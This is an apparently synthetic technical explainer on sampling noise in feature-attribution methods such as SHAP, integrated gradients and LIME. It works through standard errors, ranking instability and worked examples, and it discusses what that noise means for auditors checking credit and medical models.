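# Sampling uncertainty in attribution results used for AI audits

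## Attribution scores and what auditors use them for

Attribution methods divide the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, giving each input a score. Some methods do the same for a model's internal parts. Developers, regulators and outside auditors use the scores to explain individual decisions and to check what a model relies on. Many scores are averages over random draws, so running the same method on the same model again can give different scores and a different ranking.

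Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a credit model turns down with high confidence. They explained the refusal with SHAP, a widely used attribution method. One run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run of the same software, on the same trained model and the same application, replaced all three with savings status, checking account status and credit history. An adviser might suggest that Alice ask for a smaller loan based on the first list, or build up some savings first based on the second.

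Alice's case is worse than most. With the same kind of model on the same German credit data, the leading feature kept first place in about 96–97% of runs. But nobody can tell from a single run whether it is one of the bad cases.

### Integrated gradients and expected gradients

An attribution score indicates how much one feature (a field in a loan application, a pixel, a word) contributed to one model output, relative to a stated comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define scores relative to a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing it with a case where the cause is absent, and they use the baseline to represent that case.

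Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the model's gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the model, which turns an input into a single number such as a probability of default. The input is $x$, the baseline is $x'$, and $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are their values for feature $i$. $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the derivative measures how fast the output changes at each point when feature $i$ alone changes. The route from baseline to input is called the path, and a different path gives a different attribution method. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. If the points are evenly spaced, the calculation has no randomness, so a second run returns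 the same scores.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a simple example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and the input is $(1,1)$, so the output is 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 along the path to the input and averages $1/2$. The same is true for $x_2$ by symmetry, so each feature scores $1/2$. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, only $x_2$ changes along the path, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1. Both sets of scores are correct, even though the model and its output are the same in each case.

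In both cases the scores add up to 1, which is the output minus the baseline output. This property, completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness is a check on the total and leaves the split open, since $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $(0,1)$ both pass.

Choosing a single baseline can be awkward. With an all-black image as the baseline, for instance, black pixels can never receive any credit, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, got around this by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. They called the result expected gradients:

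$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over baselines $x'$ drawn at random from a dataset $D$ and positions $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly picks a random record and a random point on the path from it, then computes one gradient there, so it doesn't have to cover a whole path for each baseline. The documentation of the SHAP software package gives a default of 200 draws and an optional seed for the random number generator. Two people who leave the seed unset will generally get different scores.

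### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In attribution, the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large requested loan. To score payment history, the method compares the model's output with and without that feature for every combination of the other two. A coalition is the set of features that count as present in one comparison.

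Most models cannot accept a blank field, so an absent feature needs some value. SHAP-type methods take it from a background sample, a set of records that usually comes from the training data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\big]$$

This is the model's average output when the features in coalition $S$ keep the applicant's values and all the others, $\bar S$, take the values of a background record $Z$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

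$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket holds the change in output when feature $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction looks worse than it is. Line the features up in a random order, and it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. So the score is the average change that feature $i$ makes on arrival, over all possible orders. The scores sum to the output minus the average output on the background sample, which is completeness again with an average in place of a single baseline.

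In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Their definition fills in absent features with values that are plausible given the present ones. This is hard to compute, so the formula for $v(S)$ above uses the common simplification of treating the features as independent.

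Even the simplified version is expensive. The German credit data have 16 features in the version Hwang and colleagues used, which makes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, coalitions, each with its own average over the background sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only some of them and fits a linear regression whose coefficients are the scores. A coalition of $s$ features gets the weight

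$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

where $\binom{d}{s}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most: with 16 features, a coalition of one weighs about 3,400 times as much as a coalition of eight. A regression on all the coalitions would return the Shapley values exactly. By default the SHAP package uses $2d+2048$ evaluations, which for 16 features comes to 2,080.

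Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which forces the scores to add up to the correct total however few coalitions the program has tried. A correct total from Kernel SHAP is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The total from expected gradients converges to the correct value only as the number of samples grows.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed without error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, which limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

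*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of an input's words or image patches and records the model's output for each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution scores.

### Estimands, standard errors and intervals

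A method's estimand is the exact quantity it would return with unlimited computation. For the product model, suppose the background sample consists of two equally likely records, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ a score of $1/2$ with $(0,0)$ as the baseline and 0 with $(1,0)$, so the expected-gradients estimand for $x_1$ is the average, $1/4$.

A program that works by random draws estimates $1/4$ rather than computing it directly. It uses an estimator, which is a rule for turning a finite number of draws into a guess at the estimand. Here the estimator is the mean of the draws. A single draw is a poor guess because it is 0 half the time and some number between 0 and 1 the other half. The mean of 200 draws will be much closer, but it will still be off by a small amount, called the sampling error.

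No one knows the sampling error of a particular run, so statisticians describe its typical size with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated runs of the same procedure. In this example, the standard error is about 0.32 divided by the square root of the number of draws. That is 0.023 for 200 draws, so scores of 0.23 or 0.27 would not be surprising. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

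A 95% confidence interval, the common choice, extends about two standard errors either side of the score. If a run gives 0.27, the interval is roughly 0.225 to 0.315, which contains the estimand, $1/4$. The 95% refers to the procedure, meaning that about 95% of the intervals from many repeated runs would contain $1/4$. For a real model, the auditor knows neither the estimand nor the true standard error, and has to estimate the standard error from the spread of the draws or from repeated runs.

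All of this concerns how far a score is from its estimand, the quantity it estimates. Adding a third record to the background sample changes the estimand, and the old interval gives no information about the new estimand.

Some methods compute Shapley values without randomly sampling coalitions. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its coefficient times the difference between $x_i$ and the feature's average. For decision trees and tree ensembles, which are common in credit and medicine, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents TreeSHAP, an algorithm that uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in a practical amount of time. TreeSHAP has no coalition-sampling error, and rerunning it with the same settings gives the same values.

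TreeSHAP scores can still depend on a random background sample. The "interventional" option fills in absent features from background records, and the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random ones. A different random set would give somewhat different scores, though each would be exact for its own set. The "path-dependent" option avoids this variation by using counts of training records that the tree model already stores. However, it estimates a different quantity, and the two options give different scores when features are correlated.

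### What auditors claim

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. The auditors may work for the company that built the system, as long as they are separate from the engineers who built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, distinguishes evaluation, which measures properties of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Auditors use attribution scores for both, such as to rank features or to check the claim "our model does not use age."

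An auditor's access to a model affects which attribution methods they can use, and therefore how much sampling error to expect. TreeSHAP needs the model's trees and gradient methods need its gradients, while Kernel SHAP and LIME need only its outputs. Birhane and colleagues note that external auditors, who have no contract with the company, typically struggle to get the information they need. They will therefore often have to use Kernel SHAP or LIME, which rely the most on random sampling.

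Auditors draw different claims from the scores, and these claims need different evidence. Perhaps the most natural claim is that a certain feature drove a certain decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists naming the responsible factors among six things that an audit of single decisions needs under current regulation. At a minimum, the feature's score has to be large compared with its standard error. Even a score that meets this condition may not justify the word "drove", which suggests that a different value would have changed the outcome. The hiring audit tests this directly by altering the features that stand in for protected attributes and checking whether the decision changes. Score size alone did not identify the decisions that had changed.

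Lists of main reasons, like Alice's, depend on the gaps between scores. If the third and fourth features have nearly equal scores, a small sampling error in either can reverse their order, even when both scores are quite precise. These lists are particularly important to financial firms. Some lenders must legally give reasons, and BIS's *Managing explanations* (2025) treats explainability as essential for regulatory compliance and consumer trust.

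Medical audits also use cut-offs. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes an audit of a model that reads clinical notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the next day. The auditors computed SHAP scores for each word using a fixed number of model evaluations. They flagged words that were both in the top band of average absolute score and on a list of discharge-related terms, then masked them and retrained the model. For example, they masked "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". A word near the edge of the top band could be included in one run and excluded in the next, and that difference would affect the retrained model.

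Auditors also use attribution scores to check claims that a model does not rely on some attribute, such as race or age. Hwang and colleagues observe that a high score on a protected attribute indicates a substantial role in the decision and may raise legal or ethical concerns. A low score does not show that the model ignores the attribute. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give a score of zero to a feature the model ignores, but a feature with a score of zero may still matter. In the product model with baseline $(1,0)$, $x_1$ scored exactly zero even though the model always multiplies by $x_1$. Auditors must also decide which features to check. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers audits that look for a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race, and finds that closely correlated features can swap ranks when a developer retrains the model with a new random seed.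 That instability comes from training, so an exact explainer would show it too.

Auditors of language models also make claims about a model's internal components, for example that a certain component is responsible for a certain behaviour. The component's score then comes from comparing the model running normally with the model when that component is switched off or altered. Researchers usually average this effect over a set of prompts. When they assemble many components into a circuit, the choice of prompts plays the same role as the background sample in SHAP.

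## Where sampling noise comes from

Attribution programs can sample randomly at four steps: when choosing the records that supply values for absent features, the points on the path from baseline to input, the coalitions of features or the orders in which features are added, or, in LIME, the altered copies of the input. Each step adds its own noise, and with default settings, running the program twice may not reveal all of it.

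### Random draws in attribution methods

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three common ways to fill in absent features: a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features, and values that are plausible given the remaining features. A fixed baseline involves no randomness. The other two average over a whole population of values, so programs usually work with a sample. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the fixed version Baseline Shapley and the random version Random Baseline Shapley.

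The noise from this step is easy to miss. If a user supplies a background table with more than 100 records, SHAP's standard tool for tabular data samples 100 of them by default, using a random seed of 0 unless the user changes it. An auditor who reruns the program therefore gets the same 100 records each time. The scores may agree perfectly, even though another seed would have picked a different set of 100 and given somewhat different scores.

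Using 100 background records introduces sampling error if the audit defines its scores relative to all the lender's applicants, but not if it defines them relative to those exact records. Rerunning the program with default settings won't reveal this error. The documentation of SHAP's explainer for deep networks describes 100 background records as good and 1,000 as very good, because it says the variance falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ records. Strictly, the standard error falls at that rate and the variance falls as $1/N$, so using ten times as many records makes the typical error about 3.2 times smaller.

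Gradient methods also need points on the path between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients usually uses evenly spaced points, but expected gradients draws one at random for each baseline. In SHAP's version, one seed controls the choice of background record, the position on the path and some optional noise added to the input. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch models, has a very similar procedure called GradientShap. By default, SHAP takes 200 draws and Captum takes five.

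Shapley methods can sample whole paths from baseline to input. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, point out that each ordering of the features is a path that changes one feature at a time. The feature that changes on each leg gets all the credit for that leg, and the Shapley value is the average over all orderings. The 16 features of the German credit data have about 21 trillion orderings, so a program that samples paths uses a few hundred or a few thousand.

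The program can also draw coalitions directly. *RelShap* (2026) describes a two-stage method for one feature. The program first picks a coalition size from 0 to $d-1$, with each size equally likely, and then picks uniformly at random among the coalitions of that size that exclude the feature. It records how much the output changes when the feature joins. The program draws each coalition with probability equal to its Shapley weight, so the average of the recorded changes converges to the feature's Shapley value.

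Kernel SHAP also samples coalitions, but only when its evaluation budget is too small to cover them all. With 11 features, the default budget of 2,070 evaluations covers all 2,048 coalitions, so this source of noise disappears. With 12 features there are 4,096 coalitions, which exceeds the default budget, so the program has to sample. Since version 0.47, SHAP's Kernel explainer also keeps only ten features by default, so a feature ranked near tenth could get an ordinary score in one run and zero in the next.

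In LIME, the noise comes from the randomly altered copies of the input. By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies for a table row and 1,000 for an image, with no fixed seed. For a numerical field, it draws values from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and standard deviation. For a categorical field, it draws values at their training frequencies. The algorithm that divides an image into patches also uses a random seed, so two runs may score different patches.

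The 5,000 copies can provide only as much information as a much smaller sample. LIME centres its numerical draws on the average training record by default, not on the record it is explaining. For an unusual applicant, most copies therefore fall far from the applicant's record and get little weight in the regression. *Green LIME* (2025) makes the related point that some or even many of the sampled points carry no information about the model near the point of interest. If only 100 of the 5,000 copies had appreciable weight, the standard error would be about seven times what it would be with 5,000 equally weighted copies.

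*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) isolates LIME's sampling noise by rerunning the method on one record and checking which features keep appearing. It examines LIME's settings and the differences between records separately. *S-LIME* (2021) reports the same kind of test on breast cancer data, with a random forest of 500 trees as the model. LIME picked five features in each of 100 runs for one record. Only three features were picked consistently, and their order changed between runs. The paper attributes this instability to the randomly altered copies of the record and to the penalised regression that chose the five features, which makes irrelevant features more likely to be picked.

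### Integration error

Integrated gradients with evenly spaced points have no random step, but they can still be wrong. Take the product model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ again, now with input $(2,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The exact score of feature 1 is 1. Suppose the program averages the gradient at $K$ evenly spaced points, ending at the input itself, and multiplies by the feature's change from baseline, which is 2. It then returns $1+1/K$, which is 1.05 with 20 points and about 1.003 with 300. Every rerun with 20 points gives 1.05, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the score is right.

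This integration error usually shrinks much faster than sampling error. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) study a method that draws baselines at random from the line between a starting baseline and the input. They prove that the resulting average equals a single weighted integral along that line. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ random draws, but in proportion to $1/m$ with $m$ evenly spaced points on a smooth model. In their test on a three-variable function, even spacing gave errors orders of magnitude smaller for the same number of gradients. In the product example, 20 random points on the path give a standard error of 0.13, while 20 evenly spaced points give a fixed error of 0.05.

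Random sampling is useful for data with many dimensions because it works about as well there as in one dimension. A few dozen points can cover a path, which has one dimension, but a grid over a population of loan applicants with 16 fields would have $10^{16}$ points with only ten values per field.

Kamalov and colleagues also show that their method cuts attribution variance to a third. They treat the model's gradient as a smooth signal plus random noise, and the variance they report comes from the noise that reaches the score, not from differences between reruns. Their method estimates a different quantity because it gives less weight to gradients near the baseline. For a linear model, it halves every score but reduces the standard deviation by a factor of only 1.7, so the noise becomes larger relative to the score.

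Completeness is a useful check on integration error. With 20 points, the two scores in the product example add up to 2.1 instead of 2. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, recommend monitoring this gap and adding points until it is small. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, tested ordinary integrated gradients on synthetic data with 100 points per path and found a gap of less than one part in ten million. A gap this small is expected there, because the model was a linear regression, whose gradient is the same everywhere. On real gene-expression data with 6,941 features, the median gap was 0.0033 in units of the model's output.

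### The variance of an expected-gradients score

Expected gradients draw a baseline and a path position together, and it is possible to work out how much noise each contributes. Write $B$ for the random baseline. A single draw for feature $i$ is

$$G = (x_i - B_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(B + \alpha(x - B)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the baseline stays fixed and only $\alpha$ varies, the average of $G$ is the integrated-gradients score for that baseline, $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,B)$. The error of one draw therefore splits into two pieces:

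$$G - \mathrm{EG}_i = \big[G - \mathrm{IG}_i(x,B)\big] + \big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,B) - \mathrm{EG}_i\big]$$

The left bracket is the error from landing on a particular point of the path, and the right bracket is the error from having picked a particular baseline. Now square both sides and average over all draws. The product of the two brackets drops out, because the left bracket averages zero for every baseline. What remains is an instance of the law of total variance:

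$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_B\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,B)\big] + \mathbb{E}_B\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(G \mid B)\big]$$

The between-baseline part, $\mathrm{Var}_B$, measures how much the integrated-gradients score changes from one baseline to another. The within-path part is the variance along a single path, averaged over baselines.

The program reports the mean of $n$ independent draws. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the draws has variance $n\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\mathrm{Var}(G)/n$. The standard error is the square root:

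$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_B\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,B)\big] + \mathbb{E}_B\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(G \mid B)\big]}{n}}$$

The product model is simple enough to do this by hand. Keep the input at $(2,1)$, but let each coordinate of the baseline be 0 or 1 with equal chance. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which starts at $b_2$ and moves to 1 along the path. A draw for feature 1 is therefore $(2-b_1)\big(b_2+\alpha(1-b_2)\big)$, and there are four equally likely baselines:

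| Baseline | One draw for feature 1 | Average along the path | Variance along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $2\alpha$ | 1 | 0.333 |
| $(0,1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The path variances follow from the fact that a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance $1/12$. When $b_2=1$, the second feature doesn't change along the path, so the gradient is the same wherever the program samples it.

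The estimand is the average of the third column, $(1+2+0.5+1)/4 = 1.125$. The variance of those four numbers, 0.297, is the between-baseline part of the variance, and the average of the last column, 0.104, is the within-path part. They add up to a total variance of 0.401 for one draw, so the standard error with 100 draws is $\sqrt{0.401/100}$, or 0.063. A typical run gives a score between 1.06 and 1.19, and about one run in 20 falls outside 1.00 to 1.25.

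The same calculation for feature 2 gives a score of 0.625, so the two scores sum to 1.75. The output for the input is 2, and the average output over the four baselines is 0.25, since only the baseline $(1,1)$ has a non-zero output. The difference is also 1.75, so completeness holds.

About three quarters of the variance for feature 1 comes from the baselines. Computing the path integrals exactly for the same 100 baselines would lower the standard error only to 0.054. This matters when an auditor divides a fixed budget between baselines and path points.

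### The square-root rate

Errors in independent draws partly cancel, because some draws are too high and others too low. The typical error of the sum of $n$ draws grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the sum grows in proportion to $n$, so the relative error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Each additional correct decimal digit therefore takes 100 times as many draws. For feature 1, Captum's default of five draws gives a standard error of 0.28, a quarter of the score. The 100 draws that Erion and colleagues used for their image attributions would give 0.063, and SHAP's default of 200 would give 0.045. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,000 draws.

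The rate also depends on sampling a new background record from the population for each draw. Suppose an analyst picks 100 background records once and then takes 10,000 draws from them. Reruns with the same records would vary by only about 0.006, which understates the error relative to the whole population almost ninefold. That error can't fall much below 0.054, because the between-baseline variance is still divided by the number of records (100), not the number of draws (10,000).

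### Sampled orderings and coalitions

Suppose a program computes Shapley values for the same model, input and baselines. The model's output, averaged over the baselines, is 0.25 with neither feature present, 1 with only feature 1, 0.5 with only feature 2, and 2 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.75 if it joins first and 1.5 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1.125, which matches the expected gradients result. Ward and colleagues show that the two methods agree for any model built from functions of single features and products of two features.

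Each ordering gives a value 0.375 above or below the estimand, so 100 random orderings give a standard error of about 0.038. This assumes the program averages over all four baselines for every coalition it evaluates. If it instead draws one baseline for each ordering, the variance again includes the between-baseline variance of 0.297. The ordering adds another 0.313, three times the within-path variance of expected gradients. It adds more because, for each baseline, an ordering puts the second feature at one of the two ends of its range, while a random path position can fall anywhere between them. Together, the two variances raise the standard error for 100 draws to 0.078.

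With more than two features, many coalitions have the same size. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes $\mu_{i,s}$ and $\sigma^2_{i,s}$ for the mean and variance of feature $i$'s contribution over all coalitions of size $s$. For the two-stage recipe in *RelShap*, the law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i) = \mathrm{Var}_s(\mu_{i,s}) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma^2_{i,s}\big]$$

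where $D_i$ is the change in output when feature $i$ joins a randomly drawn coalition, and every size is equally likely. The variance is high if the feature matters more in large coalitions than in small ones, or if its effect depends on exactly which other features are present.

Both are forms of interaction between features. If a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, a single draw gives its exact Shapley value, however large that value is. A linear regression therefore has no coalition noise. Expected gradients are still noisy for the same regression, because $x_i - B_i$ changes with the baseline.

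The noise also depends on how a program uses its model evaluations. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) compares the method above with one that uses every evaluation to update the scores of all features at once. The second method needs fewer evaluations, but its variance depends on the size of the outputs rather than on the differences between them. It would therefore work poorly for a model whose output is always near 100 and moves by only 1 or 2.

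### Completeness and precision

Attribution scores can add up to the correct total even when each score is wrong. In the two-feature example, a single ordering gives features 1 and 2 scores of either 0.75 and 1, or 1.5 and 0.25. Both pairs sum to 1.75, but every individual score is off by 0.375. In the first pair, feature 2 also scores higher than feature 1, which reverses the correct order.

Mei and Lin describe the same weakness in a common banking practice. When a forecast of credit losses changes between two runs, analysts often replace the old inputs with the new ones one at a time and credit each input with the resulting change. The contributions add up to the total change in the forecast for any order of replacement, but a different order can assign materially different amounts to the portfolio, the economic scenario and the models. Averaging over random orderings reduces this problem.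 Mei and Lin say that analysts should still report the sampling uncertainty, because a finite number of orderings does not completely remove the effect of order. Analysts can't judge that uncertainty from the total, which is exact for any number of orderings.

With expected gradients the total is random too, so completeness is a real test, though a weak one. Captum can report a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in outputs for the baselines it drew, and its documentation suggests this gap as a possible proxy for correctness. Suppose all five default draws pick baselines with $b_2=1$, which happens in one run out of 32. The second feature never changes, so the gap is exactly zero for every draw, even though that feature's score is zero instead of 0.625 and the first feature's score averages 1.5 instead of 1.125.

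A large gap is clear evidence of a problem, but the gap can still be small when large errors cancel or when the sample of baselines doesn't represent the population.

### Close scores and unstable rankings

Rankings depend on the difference between two scores, which has its own standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_1,\hat\phi_2)}$$

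Here $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the computed scores. Their covariance is positive if they tend to be too high together and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

Suppose savings status has a true score of 0.30 and loan duration 0.29, and each computed score has a standard error of 0.01, or about 3% of the score. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the true gap of 0.01. About 24% of runs would then rank the two features in the wrong order. Reducing that to 2.5% would take nearly eight times as many draws, and halving the true gap would quadruple the required number.

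The errors in different features' scores often aren't independent. When a method forces the scores to add up to a fixed total, overestimating one feature's score means underestimating others. With only two features, the error in the difference is twice the error in each score, rather than the 1.4 times that independent errors would give. Expected gradients have no such constraint, but their errors are also negatively correlated in the product example. With 100 draws, the two scores have standard errors of 0.063 and 0.073, and their difference has a standard error of 0.112, compared with 0.096 if the errors were independent.

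The true gap there is 0.5, so 100 draws are plenty, but five are too few. Each draw changes the difference by 0, 2, −1 or 1 with equal chance, depending on the baseline. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of five draws, about 12% put feature 2 ahead and another 10% produce a tie, even though feature 1's true score is nearly twice feature 2's.

Longer rankings have more neighbouring pairs of features that can swap places. A ranking of ten features has nine such pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of swapping, independently of the others, about 37% of runs would contain at least one swap. For a top-k set, the $k$ features with the largest scores, only swaps across the cut-off matter, but a single near-tie there can be enough to change the set.

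With enough draws, sampling will eventually show which of two features has the larger Shapley value, unless the two values are exactly equal. They are equal if the model treats the features symmetrically and the features have the same value in the input and the same distribution in the background data. Which feature ranks first is then random at any sample size.

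## How large the noise is for input features

Alice's conflicting explanations come from a study by Hwang and colleagues, which measured how often reruns change the features a lender would name. The study used four datasets: the German credit data, medical records for predicting diabetes, census data for predicting income (ACS Income), and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (a boosted-tree model), a small neural network, and an FT-Transformer (a larger neural network designed for tables).

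They then explained every test record five times with Kernel SHAP, keeping the model the same but using a new sample of 100 background records for each run. In a separate experiment they changed the model's training seed instead. Retraining usually changed the explanations more than changing the explainer's seed did on the two small datasets, while the explainer's seed mattered more on the two large ones.

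### Repeated SHAP runs on tabular data

The five runs form ten pairs, and the researchers compared the two explanations in each pair in three ways. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores, so it depends on the size of the changes and ignores the features' order. Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index of the two sets of top-three features. It is 0 if the sets match, and 0.5, 0.8 or 1 if one, two or three features differ. Rank-biased overlap compares the full rankings and gives more weight to the top places.

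These results are for the FT-Transformer with 100 background records. The first figure in each pair is for random sampling and the second for CTE ("Compress Then Explain"), which picks 100 real records that together resemble the whole training set.

| Dataset | Leading feature differs between two runs | Leading feature differs somewhere in five runs | Top-three set differs between two runs (random sampling) |
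|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% / 4.9% | 8.1% / 10.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% / 7.3% | 11.4% / 15.2% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% / 32.0% | 67.7% / 62.0% | 49% |

On ACS Income, the top-three sets differed in 24% of pairs. Agreement was by far the worst on Give Me Some Credit, where, for two thirds of borrowers, five runs did not all agree on the most important feature.

The noise on Give Me Some Credit comes from the background sample, because the program's budget of 1,024 coalitions covered every coalition of the dataset's ten features. The budget also covered every coalition on Diabetes and ACS Income, which have eight features each. On German Credit it covered only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions, and the researchers' seed did not control all of the coalition sampling, so their main results there mix noise from the background sample with noise from coalition sampling.

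The percentages for Give Me Some Credit are less precise than they look. The 90,000 comparisons come from ten pairs of runs for each of 9,000 test borrowers, but every borrower was run with the same five seeds, so the comparisons may rest on as few as five background samples. The ten pairs also overlap, since each run appears in four of them. Another five samples could give a noticeably different rate.

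### Reference levels for disagreement

A distance of 0.4 means little on its own, so Hwang and colleagues also worked out how far apart two explanations would be under simple models of chance. For Euclidean distance, they imagined splitting a total credit of $T$ among the features at random, twice. The typical distance between the two splits is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\kappa}\Big(1-\sum_i m_i^2\Big)}$$

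where $m_i$ is the share of the credit that feature $i$ gets on average, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the splits less variable. The researchers fixed $T$ at 0.4 and let about a third of the features, the leading ones, take 60–80% of the credit on average. They tried several values of that share and of $\kappa$, and used the lowest result as their threshold.

For Give Me Some Credit, the threshold is about 0.125. Explanations from random background samples were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation that used the full training set, so two runs would typically be about 0.01 apart. As these distances would suggest, the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Two SHAP runs agree far better than two random splits of the attribution credit would, but this is a very weak test of agreement.

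For rankings, the study used the Mallows model, which starts from one central order and makes a ranking less likely by a factor $q$ for each pair of features in the wrong order. It tried $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 and again took the lowest average distance as the threshold. On German Credit, this gave a Jaccard distance of 0.298. Top-three sets that differ at all are at least 0.5 apart, so any change of membership exceeds the threshold. The 24–49% of comparisons that exceeded the threshold in the study are therefore those in which the set of top-three features changed.

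Two rankings drawn from the Mallows model with $q=0.3$ have different top-three sets about 57% of the time. The real runs differed less often than that, so those figures don't mean "worse than chance". The raw frequencies are more useful to an auditor because they don't depend on a choice of $q$.

The difference between the two measures still matters, because negligible changes in the scores can change the ranking of features with close scores. An auditor who reports only the average change could call an explanation stable even though its list of main reasons changes in half of all reruns.

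### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared how stable explanations were for confident predictions (probability above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, some models had less stable explanations for the confident predictions. The researchers suggest that the attribution scores in these cases are small and close together, so small errors reorder them, but they did not test this directly.

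Alice's model gave a 94% probability that she was a bad credit risk. Her five runs came out as follows:

| Feature | Median score | Lowest and highest score | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
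| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
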